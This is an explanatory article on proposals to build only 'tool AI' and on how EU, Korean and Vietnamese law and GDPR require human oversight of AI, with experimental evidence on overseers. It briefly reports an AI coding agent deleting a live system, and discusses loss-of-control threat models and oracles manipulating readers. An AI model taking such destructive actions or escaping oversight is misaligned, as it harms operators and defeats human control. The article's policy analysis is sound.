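# Tool-AI principles in enacted law and official government positions

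## What do proposals to build only tool AI ask of governments?

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that stays under human direction because its designers have limited its autonomy, generality or capability. A route planner, for example, works out the best way to the airport and leaves the decision and the driving to a person. Tool AI is usually contrasted with agents, which pursue a goal through many actions with little or no human approval of each.

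In the 2020s a number of researchers and campaigners called on governments to act on this engineering distinction. Their tool-only programme would permit tool AI and forbid, or at least block, systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. They most fear loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Officials often use language similar to that of advocates for tool-only AI. Ministries promise controllable AI, and diplomats agree that machines should serve people. Some of these statements closely resemble the advocates' proposals but are unrelated to them, so it helps to know exactly what the advocates want before looking for it in statutes.

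### Where the idea came from

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. The institute wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI goals compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky objected that it had overlooked a safer option, building an AI that does not act on goals at all.

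Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the result can change the settings or ignore it. He illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises that calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate effects of A and the other actions that scored well, whereas the agent executes A. In most software the calculation and the execution are separate steps, so he thought programmers could simply leave the execution out, even in a machine far more intelligent than people. He distinguished a tool, which in his view has no goal, from an "oracle", which he took to be a goal-driven system that people confine and question.

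Karnofsky had raised the idea earlier, in a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute (GiveWell, 2011). *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay critical of the idea, also traces it to 2011. The essay lists problems with oracles too. Their answers might manipulate the people who read them, and people can misuse even a safe oracle.

This early version restricts only an AI's power to act and sets no limit on its intelligence or generality. It also asks almost nothing of governments. Karnofsky considered that rival teams might build agents anyway to gain power. His remedy was "security measures" to stop people from launching unsafe agents, but he did not say who should apply them.

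The policy programme came later, and its fullest statement is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a long essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded and directs the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. By then companies were building agents for sale. General-purpose AI had mostly behaved like a tool, but Aguirre attributed this largely to the systems being too unreliable to trust with complex actions. If each step of a 20-step task is 97% reliable, the whole task succeeds only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). As reliability improves, this limit disappears, so keeping AI tool-like would require somebody to impose another.

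### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre takes the letters in AGI, normally short for artificial general intelligence, to stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He uses AGI to mean the combination of all three at a high level, which he says only humans have so far.

Most familiar systems have one or two of these properties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, reproduces his diagram and adds examples. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is highly intelligent in one narrow domain. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A future self-driving car that drove better than any human would be both autonomous and intelligent, but the document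 rates its risk of loss of control as negligible because the car can only drive.

The objection is to the combination of all three properties, because people keep some control over a system that lacks one of them. A narrow system behaves within a predictable range. A passive one gives information, and a person decides whether to act. A weak one does work that experts can still check. When a system has all three properties at a superhuman level, Aguirre thinks that control fails for structural reasons. He asks the reader to imagine heading a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics which holds that a controller needs roughly as many knobs and dials as the system has degrees of freedom. A person in charge of a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, would be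 like "a fern controlling General Motors". In a follow-up essay, reported in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), Aguirre warns that increasingly capable systems will absorb power from people.

This argument is strongest against superintelligence, though Aguirre concedes that even there the formal results behind it are less thorough than ordinary mathematics. Against a system that only matches human experts, he relies more on social dangers: the replacement of workers, the concentration of power in a few firms and a race between states.

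*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) objects to full autonomy itself, citing research that finds risks to people rise with autonomy. Legislators who took that view would have to address self-driving cars. Under Aguirre's proposal, they could leave those cars to traffic law, but would need a way to measure three properties at once.

The properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre acknowledges in a note that greatly increasing any one of them tends to increase the others, and that an extremely capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests deliberately training models to plan poorly, or building systems that avoid questions about what to do. His legal definition of a passive system accounts for this problem by requiring that the system have very limited ability to act without direct human involvement "even under modest modification".

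Aguirre would still allow narrow expert systems, general systems that answer questions but do not act, and general systems with human-level but not superhuman ability. Engineers could also combine components into larger systems, provided that people can follow how the parts work together. If a permitted system acts by itself, he wants a guarantee that limits its scope of action, meaning a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Permitted tools could still do harm, and he compares them to a chainsaw and the systems he would prohibit to a pet tiger.

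Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little under the ban. In *Chapter 9* of the web edition of Keep the Future Human, he accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real loss. But he argues that people who wait can still have most of the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe is final. The ban is therefore open to revision, and people might one day choose to build more powerful systems, once scientific understanding has caught up and there has been a worldwide discussion.

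### The four measures

Aguirre argues that governments must prohibit some developments, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage powerful general AI short of that. Two of his four measures concern computation, which he favours regulating because a handful of companies make the specialised chips and regulators can count operations far more easily than they can measure intelligence. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

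**Compute accounting.** A standards body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, would define how to count the computation used in training and running a model. Developers would then report every model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second in operation. Aguirre equates that speed, very roughly, with a thousand of the H100 chips common in early 2025. Developers would at first submit good-faith quarterly estimates, and later cryptographic proof. A model's total would include the computation spent on any earlier models it was derived from, so developers could not avoid the rules by training a small model on the output of a large one (distillation).

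**Compute caps.** States would set a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any output and 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed of operation. No model trained by March 2025 had used that much total computation. Aguirre estimates that an ordinary language model needs about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a human, so the speed cap would be at least ten thousand times higher. But he also estimates that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, needed about 10^20 FLOP per second to solve abstract puzzles as fast as a competent person, so the cap would limit systems of that kind to roughly human speed.

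Enforcement would rely partly on the chips themselves, which manufacturers could design to reveal their location, restrict which other chips they connect to, or stop working when a licence runs out. In Aguirre's worked example, the United States government first asks companies to halt any training run above the cap and, within about a year, requires registration of runs above 10^25 FLOP. It then negotiates with China and other chip-making countries to set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

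Aguirre acknowledges that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for the same performance. In image recognition, that requirement has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. If frontier models followed that rate, a fixed cap would be about a hundred times looser in effect after five years. The agency could lower the cap, but Aguirre accepts that limiting computation might eventually stop being useful.

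The law would treat building or operating a highly autonomous, general and capable system as an abnormally dangerous activity and hold developers **strictly liable** for harm, so victims would not have to prove fault. Liability would also be joint and several, meaning a victim could recover full damages from any responsible party, and the parties would then divide the bill among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a dangerous project to stop. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, that it used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow, or that it comes with a sufficient guarantee of safety and control. Aguirre values this measure partly because a legislature could pass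 it before detailed technical standards exist.

**Graded safety standards.** A regulator would license systems in five tiers, according to how many of the three properties they have in strong form.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
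| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

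A safety case here is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. "Strong" autonomy means that a system can carry out many-step tasks that matter in the real world without significant human oversight, or could easily be made to. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for, and strong intelligence means human expert level. By these definitions, Aguirre puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in RT-1 because it is strong only in generality. MuZero, a game-learning program from DeepMind, is in RT-2 because it is strong in both generality and intelligence.

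Only the top tier is an outright ban, and international agreement could lift it. A system with all three properties but less computation stays lawful if its developer can guarantee bounded risk. Aguirre expects that few could, and that the liability rules would deter the rest. The best-known form of the tool-only programme would therefore prohibit superintelligence and set conditions on AGI so demanding that, for now, they would work much like a prohibition. *A Narrow Path*, a rival plan that Aguirre also endorses, would route all frontier development through a single international body and rely on categorical bans.

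The Keep the Future Human campaign's home page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, calls all four measures politically feasible and possible with existing technology. The essay itself is more cautious and says the political and social will is missing.

### Two meanings of "tool"

A minister who calls AI a tool usually means that its purpose should be to serve people and not the reverse. In proposals to build only tool AI, the word refers to a limit on design, and a system counts as a tool only if it lacks certain properties or has them in a weak form. An autonomous agent that ran a hospital's whole administration for the benefit of patients would fulfil the minister's purpose but break the design limit.

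Almost anyone can agree that AI should serve as a tool for people, since agreeing rules out no product. Aguirre complains that developers like to portray their systems as tools for human empowerment while building ever more capable, goal-directed agents. Governments can also endorse the purpose without restricting such systems. The preamble of the European Union's 2024 AI Act says that AI should serve as a tool for people, but Aguirre faults the Act for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

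### Three questions to put to a law

**Does the rule limit the system itself, or only its use?** A ban on letting software sentence offenders limits only use, because developers can still build any software, whereas a cap on training computation limits what they can build. Rules that place heavier burdens on a system because of its properties, as Aguirre's liability regime would, also count as limits on the system, even though they raise costs rather than forbid anything. A duty of human oversight, which requires that people can monitor, override or stop a system in use, is harder to classify, because it may require the developer to build in a stop button without limiting the system's autonomy, generality or intelligence.

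Official principles and declarations that no court enforces are soft law, which isn't legally binding. A bill isn't binding until a legislature passes it, and many statutes only start to apply some years after they are adopted.

**Did the wording come from tool-AI advocates or from another tradition?** Data protection lawyers were writing about automated decisions, product safety regulators about emergency stops, and arms control diplomats about human control of weapons, all for reasons unrelated to AGI. A provision written before 2011 can't have borrowed from the tool-AI literature, which didn't exist yet. For newer texts, the best evidence is an acknowledged source, and a shared phrase such as "human control" proves little. The origin matters because courts and regulators tend to interpret a provision in light of the problem it was meant to solve.

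*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* draws on a tool-AI proposal and discusses limits on AI systems, but it obliges nobody to adopt them. It credits the three-property diagram to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and its steering committee included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, whom Aguirre thanks for comments on the manuscript. For autonomy, it discusses sandboxing, which restricts the ways an agent can affect the outside world. For generality, it discusses "machine unlearning", which suppresses a model's abilities in chosen dangerous fields. For intelligence, it proposes matching a system's ability to the difficulty and danger of the task. The document describes itself as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document".

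### A test system

Abstract questions about limits are easy to answer too generously, so it helps to test every law against the same imagined product. Suppose a company has built a general-purpose agent that is expert at most desk work and can run unattended for days. A customer gives it a goal on Friday evening. Over the weekend it writes and runs code, moves money between accounts and negotiates with suppliers by email. Nobody checks on it until Monday.

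The agent is well outside what the advocates would call a tool. In Karnofsky's terms, it executes the action, whereas a tool would display it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on the power to halt AI agents, describes a scale of autonomy that runs from tools that only propose actions for human approval to systems that run continuously, subject only to a human override. The agent sits at or near the far end of that scale. Under Aguirre's definitions it is strong in all three properties, which places it in RT-3 or, above the compute caps, in RT-4. It may still fall short of what he calls full AGI, which requires performance at or beyond the level of top experts across roughly all intellectual work. Such a product is also plausible. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that companies were shifting their effort towards autonomous, expert-level, general-purpose agents, and the Singapore document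 records a sharp rise that year in both the deployment of agents and their autonomy.

For each law, one can then ask whether the company may train the system, whether it may sell it, and whether the customer may let it run unsupervised. If the law only bars customers from using the system for certain purposes, such as screening job applicants, or requires them to appoint someone to oversee it, the law governs use.

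### Can a law reach the same end by other means?

An obvious objection to this yardstick is that it rewards governments for copying one design theory, when the real aim is to keep people in control. A state might do that by licensing operators, requiring trained staff at the controls or keeping AI out of a few critical roles, yet still score badly on the question about limits. Karnofsky's own account gives this objection some support. In it, people widen a tool's freedom to collect data step by step, dropping human review wherever experience has shown that a step works as intended. Regulation of this kind would depend on a system's track record and wouldn't require a permanent limit on a kind of system.

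The advocates answer that rules on use come too late. Aguirre argues that once a company has spent heavily on a system, the pressure to deploy it becomes enormous, and somebody may leak or steal it. He calls it "a dangerous road" to develop systems first and decide afterwards whether they are deeply unsafe. Rules on use also depend on every user behaving well and on overseers keeping up with the system, which he thinks people cannot do when a machine is much faster and more capable than they are.

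This is a serious reply for superintelligence, if one accepts the argument about ferns and General Motors. It is weaker for the test system, which is expert but not superhuman. Aguirre himself cites aircraft and medicine regulators as examples to follow, and they let firms develop a product before deciding whether anyone may use it, though model weights are much easier to copy than an airliner. A poor score therefore means that a government has not adopted the advocates' design limits. Whether its citizens are less safe depends largely on how well human oversight works in practice.

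## What do laws that require human oversight demand?

Governments that want people to stay in charge of AI usually require human oversight by law. The most detailed requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which derives partly from an older right in data protection law. South Korea and Vietnam have since enacted their own oversight duties.

### Which systems the EU rule covers

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its developer intends, and being highly capable or autonomous isn't enough by itself. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. First, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law already requires an outside body to assess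 that product. Second, a system can qualify if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A simple program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while a far more capable one that writes software usually isn't.

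An Annex III system can escape the high-risk category if it plays only a minor part in a decision, for example by performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for an assessment that a person then makes. A system that profiles people can never use this exemption, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to take a system out of the category, because a reviewer changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people use it, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary of the draft guidelines. But the law firm Freshfields notes that the degree of human involvement may help a company argue that its system plays only a preparatory part. Companies therefore have a modest incentive to keep a system in an advisory role, at least for the decisions listed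 in Annex III.

The Act exempts some systems entirely, including those for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes and those built solely for scientific research.

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it follows official European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly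 updated timeline.

As of December 2026, Article 14 is enacted law, but no company has to follow it yet. Some systems may remain exempt for longer, because the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Developers and users of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

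### What Article 14 requires of the provider

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider. Its opening paragraph, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.

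The provider can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be commensurate with the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. A more autonomous system therefore needs stronger oversight, but the article sets no level at which autonomy becomes unlawful.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseer must be able to do. For a system that ranks job applicants, they might work out as follows:

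- **Understand** what the system can and can't do well enough to monitor it and notice when something has gone wrong, such as a sudden run of rejections from one university.
- **Resist automation bias**, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. The provider might add a reminder, or ask the recruiter for an opinion before showing the ranking.
- **Interpret** the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean an 80% chance of something or merely a place in the top fifth.
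- **Override** the system by ignoring or reversing a result, or by deciding not to use the system at all in a particular case.
- **Stop** the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider must make these things possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves it a good deal of discretion. The list covers only the overseer's abilities, and does not limit what the system may do between human interventions or how many different tasks it can perform.

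The Act comes closest to such a limit in recital 73 of its explanatory preamble, under which oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override. An engineer building tool AI could start from that sentence. But a recital only guides the interpretation of the binding articles, and this one doesn't specify which constraints a system needs.

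Article 14 does require a human decision before action in one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so for this use the system must work like Karnofsky's tool. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which have some of the most obvious reasons to identify people at a distance.

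### What falls to the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of those who deploy high-risk AI systems. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support they need. It must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer must also tell workers before it uses a high-risk system on them.

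How much the law requires of deployers is disputed. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that providers must design for oversight and explain how to carry it out, but that deployers have no clear duty to put those measures into practice. It reads the monitoring duty as passive observation. Article 26 can also be read the opposite way. It obliges deployers to use a system in accordance with its instructions, and it protects their freedom to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That phrase makes little sense if deployers may ignore the measures. On this reading, a deployer can choose how to staff the work but must ensure that somebody does it. The EU's courts have not settled the point, because the duty does not yet apply.

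Article 26 also sets no maximum number of cases per overseer and no minimum time per case, and it does not require deployers to show that their overseers catch errors. Experiments on human overseers give reason to worry about these omissions.

### The older right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refusal of a loan or a job would normally qualify, while a film recommendation would not.

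There are three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, must meet stricter conditions.

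Companies could long avoid Article 22 of the GDPR easily by having an employee sign off a machine's recommendation. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay and passed the score to lenders, one of which refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, neither company would answer for the decision, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would not have refused the loan. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds companies even if nobody invokes it.

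SCHUFA's software is narrow, and it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense because it calculates and displays a result while somebody else acts on it. The court nevertheless treated its output as an automated decision, because in practice people deferred to it. Whether Article 22 applies depends on who or what effectively makes significant decisions about a person, not on whether the software is a tool or an agent. An agent that made no such decisions could run for months without triggering the article.

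The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, then relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that generally permit significant automated decisions, provided that the organisation informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. This intervention often comes only after the decision has been made. The tighter restrictions remain mainly for decisions that rely on sensitive data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so a token signature does not count as human involvement.

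### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its equivalent of the EU's high-risk category is "high-impact" AI, which may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, health care, recruitment and lending. Under Article 34, a business that supplies such AI must provide for human management and supervision, manage risks, explain results as far as technically feasible, and keep records. Article 14 of the EU Act spells out what a supervisor must be able to do, but the Korean Act leaves that detail to the science ministry. The ministry can order a business to correct a breach and fine one that disobeys up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The Act's basic principles cover safety, reliability and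 people's access to explanations, but none bars AI from taking over human authority.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 4 sets out the principle that AI serves people and does not replace their authority and responsibility. It also requires that people keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene in all of the systems' decisions and actions. Providers of high-risk systems must also design them so that people can supervise them and intervene.

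Taken literally, this principle goes further than anything in the EU's Article 14, because it covers every AI system and every action. Its operative words concern the ability to intervene, so it is not a tool-only rule, though it resembles one. A company can preserve that ability by giving its customer a remote pause control, even if the agent takes thousands of steps without approval. The clause on authority and responsibility is most naturally read as a rule about accountability, which stops officials and firms from blaming software for a decision. A regulator could base stricter rules on the principle, but it does not itself ban companies from building any particular kind of system.

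### Where the wording came from

European law restricted automated decisions long before anyone debated tool AI. A French statute of January 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred other decision-makers from relying on such a profile alone. The EU's 1995 data protection directive established a similar right across the member states, and Article 22 of the GDPR developed from it. These lawmakers worried that officials would judge people by their files alone and that nobody would listen to objections, not that machines might outwit people.

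The phrase "human agency and oversight" comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of 52 experts wrote for the European Commission in April 2019. It is the first of the seven requirements in the guidelines, which cite the GDPR right in explaining it. Recital 27 of the AI Act names the guidelines and repeats the seven requirements as principles. It uses "tool" to describe AI's purpose, defining human agency and oversight to mean that people develop and use AI "as a tool that serves people" and can appropriately control and oversee it.

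The experts distinguished three kinds of human oversight and did not insist that people approve each step. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervision agency, repeats their scheme almost word for word. People can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, intervene during its design and monitor its operation, or keep a general power to decide when and how to use it. The agency says that intervening in every cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. It adds, again following the experts, that a system needs stricter checks and governance when people can oversee it less. This approach lets a developer compensate for weak oversight with these measures, whereas Aguirre would treat weak oversight of a highly capable general system as grounds for refusing permission.

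Product safety law was the other main source. Since at least 2006, EU rules on machinery have required manufacturers to fit emergency stops. The Commission's white paper of February 2020, which outlined its AI legislation, gave the example of a stop button in a driverless car. The Commission's formal proposal in April 2021 already contained the five abilities in nearly their present form.

The available evidence suggests that the oversight article owes its content to data protection and product safety rather than to tool-AI advocates. At least one of the 52 experts knew the tool-AI idea well: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had discussed it with Karnofsky in 2011. But Tallinn had taken the other side in that discussion, and neither the guidelines nor the Act credits the tool-AI literature. Another member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, made a proposal closer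 to the tool-only programme, and it is the only known attempt to add something like a prohibition. He wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that he and a colleague had drafted "red lines" for the group, among them the use of AI that people can no longer understand or control. The published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. The Future of Life Institute later lobbied over the AI Act, chiefly for rules on general-purpose AI.

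### The test system under Article 14

European law has no special category for a product like the test system, the general-purpose agent that a customer leaves to work alone over a weekend. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking on them as preliminary. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", so the drafters expected some systems to act with little supervision.

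The company does not have to comply with Article 14 while it trains the agent. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act's duties begin when the company sells the agent in the EU or starts using it there itself.

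Whether the agent is then high-risk depends largely on what the company tells its customers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by the field they work in, the outside actions they take and the people whose rights they affect. Under this classification, an agent that writes software or pays invoices is not normally high-risk, one that screens job applicants is, and a finance agent becomes high-risk once it judges creditworthiness. Everything the agent does over the weekend could therefore fall outside the high-risk category. But the company is selling a general-purpose product, and under the draft guidelines, a provider that presents its system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses is deemed to intend those uses as well. A disclaimer in the terms of service will not help if the advertisements contradict it. Dividing the work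 among several linked agents won't help either, because the Commission would assess them as a single system.

A general-purpose agent therefore does carry a legal burden here, but the company can avoid it by excluding the listed uses clearly and consistently in all its materials. Article 14 would then no longer apply to the agent, even if its abilities stayed the same. If a customer then used it to sift CVs, the customer would take on the provider's duties, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains.

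If the company prefers to keep the high-risk uses and comply, it could supply a plain account of the agent's weaknesses, a warning against over-reliance, and a dashboard that shows each action with the reason for it. It could also add alerts for unusual behaviour, controls for undoing reversible actions, and a button that halts the agent once it has finished or cancelled any half-completed transaction. Its instructions could require a trained employee to be on call. None of this would reduce how many steps the agent takes without approval or the range of work it can do. The customer is more constrained. If the agent were doing high-risk work such as screening applicants, leaving it unwatched until Monday would probably breach the duty to monitor, but having one employee with a phone might be enough to comply.

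Some lawyers think the article could require more. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, published by Tech Policy Press, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) observe that an agent that places orders and executes payments may have no safe state to return to. They cite a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. Similarly, a stop button pressed on Saturday afternoon would not recover money the agent had sent that morning. If regulators read "safe state" strictly, the company might have to make the agent wait for approval before any irreversible action, which would really limit its autonomy. The text leaves some room for this reading, since oversight must be commensurate with risk. But the company could argue that the five abilities are required only where appropriate and proportionate, and that halting in a safe state need not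 mean reversing everything the agent has already done.

Nannini and colleagues raise a different obstacle. An agent's behaviour may change, or drift, as it gathers memories and adapts to results. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot at present satisfy the Act, which would keep some agents out of high-risk work. They propose that the provider start with a complete inventory of the agent's outside actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A company that did this and could account for changes in behaviour would overcome this obstacle, and could still sell an agent as general and independent as before.

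## Does mandated oversight leave people in control?

A tool leaves its user in control both formally and in practice. Oversight laws are meant to provide similar control over systems that are not tools, by ensuring that a person can reject or reverse whatever the system recommends or does, or switch the system off. But people control the outcome only if they notice that something is wrong, judge correctly that they know better, and act before the harm occurs.

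The best-known obstacle is automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. A person may follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, describes the opposite error, "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake discount its forecasts even though it still outperforms the human alternative. A law that only guarantees people the power to override a machine doesn't prevent either error.

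### Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues against relying on such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies. Some forbid solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, or that human involvement be "meaningful", a word the United Kingdom has since put into statute. All of them depend on people being able to oversee an algorithm effectively, and Green argues that the evidence contradicts this. Officials both defer to algorithms and override them when they should not, and neither training nor explanations of the algorithm's reasoning reliably helps. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, supports his argument. Human monitors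 in the experiment were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

Green also thinks these policies cause harm. Suppose a legislature is worried about a program that scores families for benefit fraud, and approves it on condition that a caseworker makes the final decision. If the caseworker can't catch the program's errors, the condition has made a faulty program acceptable without improving it. When the program wrongly flags a family, the agency and the vendor can also blame the caseworker who signed the decision, although she did not choose the program and may have had only a few minutes to review the file. Green raised the problem of time again in the Financial Times in February 2025, citing overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

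The argument that mandated oversight misplaces blame and gives false reassurance depends on how well overseers actually perform. A caseworker who caught most errors would make the program safer and could fairly answer for her decisions.

### What happens when people check an AI's advice

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested oversight in hiring and lending, which the AI Act lists as high-risk uses. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each professional's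 pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

One group chose without AI help, and another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

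Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. Yet participants often went against the AI's recommendations. Even when it put one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by following the AI throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

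The result is discouraging for a legal mandate, because a discriminatory AI shifted these professionals' choices in its direction even though they could override it, knew its weakness and constantly used their discretion. However, they weren't appointed overseers with a duty to look for discrimination, and they couldn't learn during the exercise how their earlier choices had turned out. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants asked for such feedback and for guidance on when to override. They also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which training in AI might not change. The Commission's summary of the research, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and presents the findings as input for AI Act standards and guidelines.

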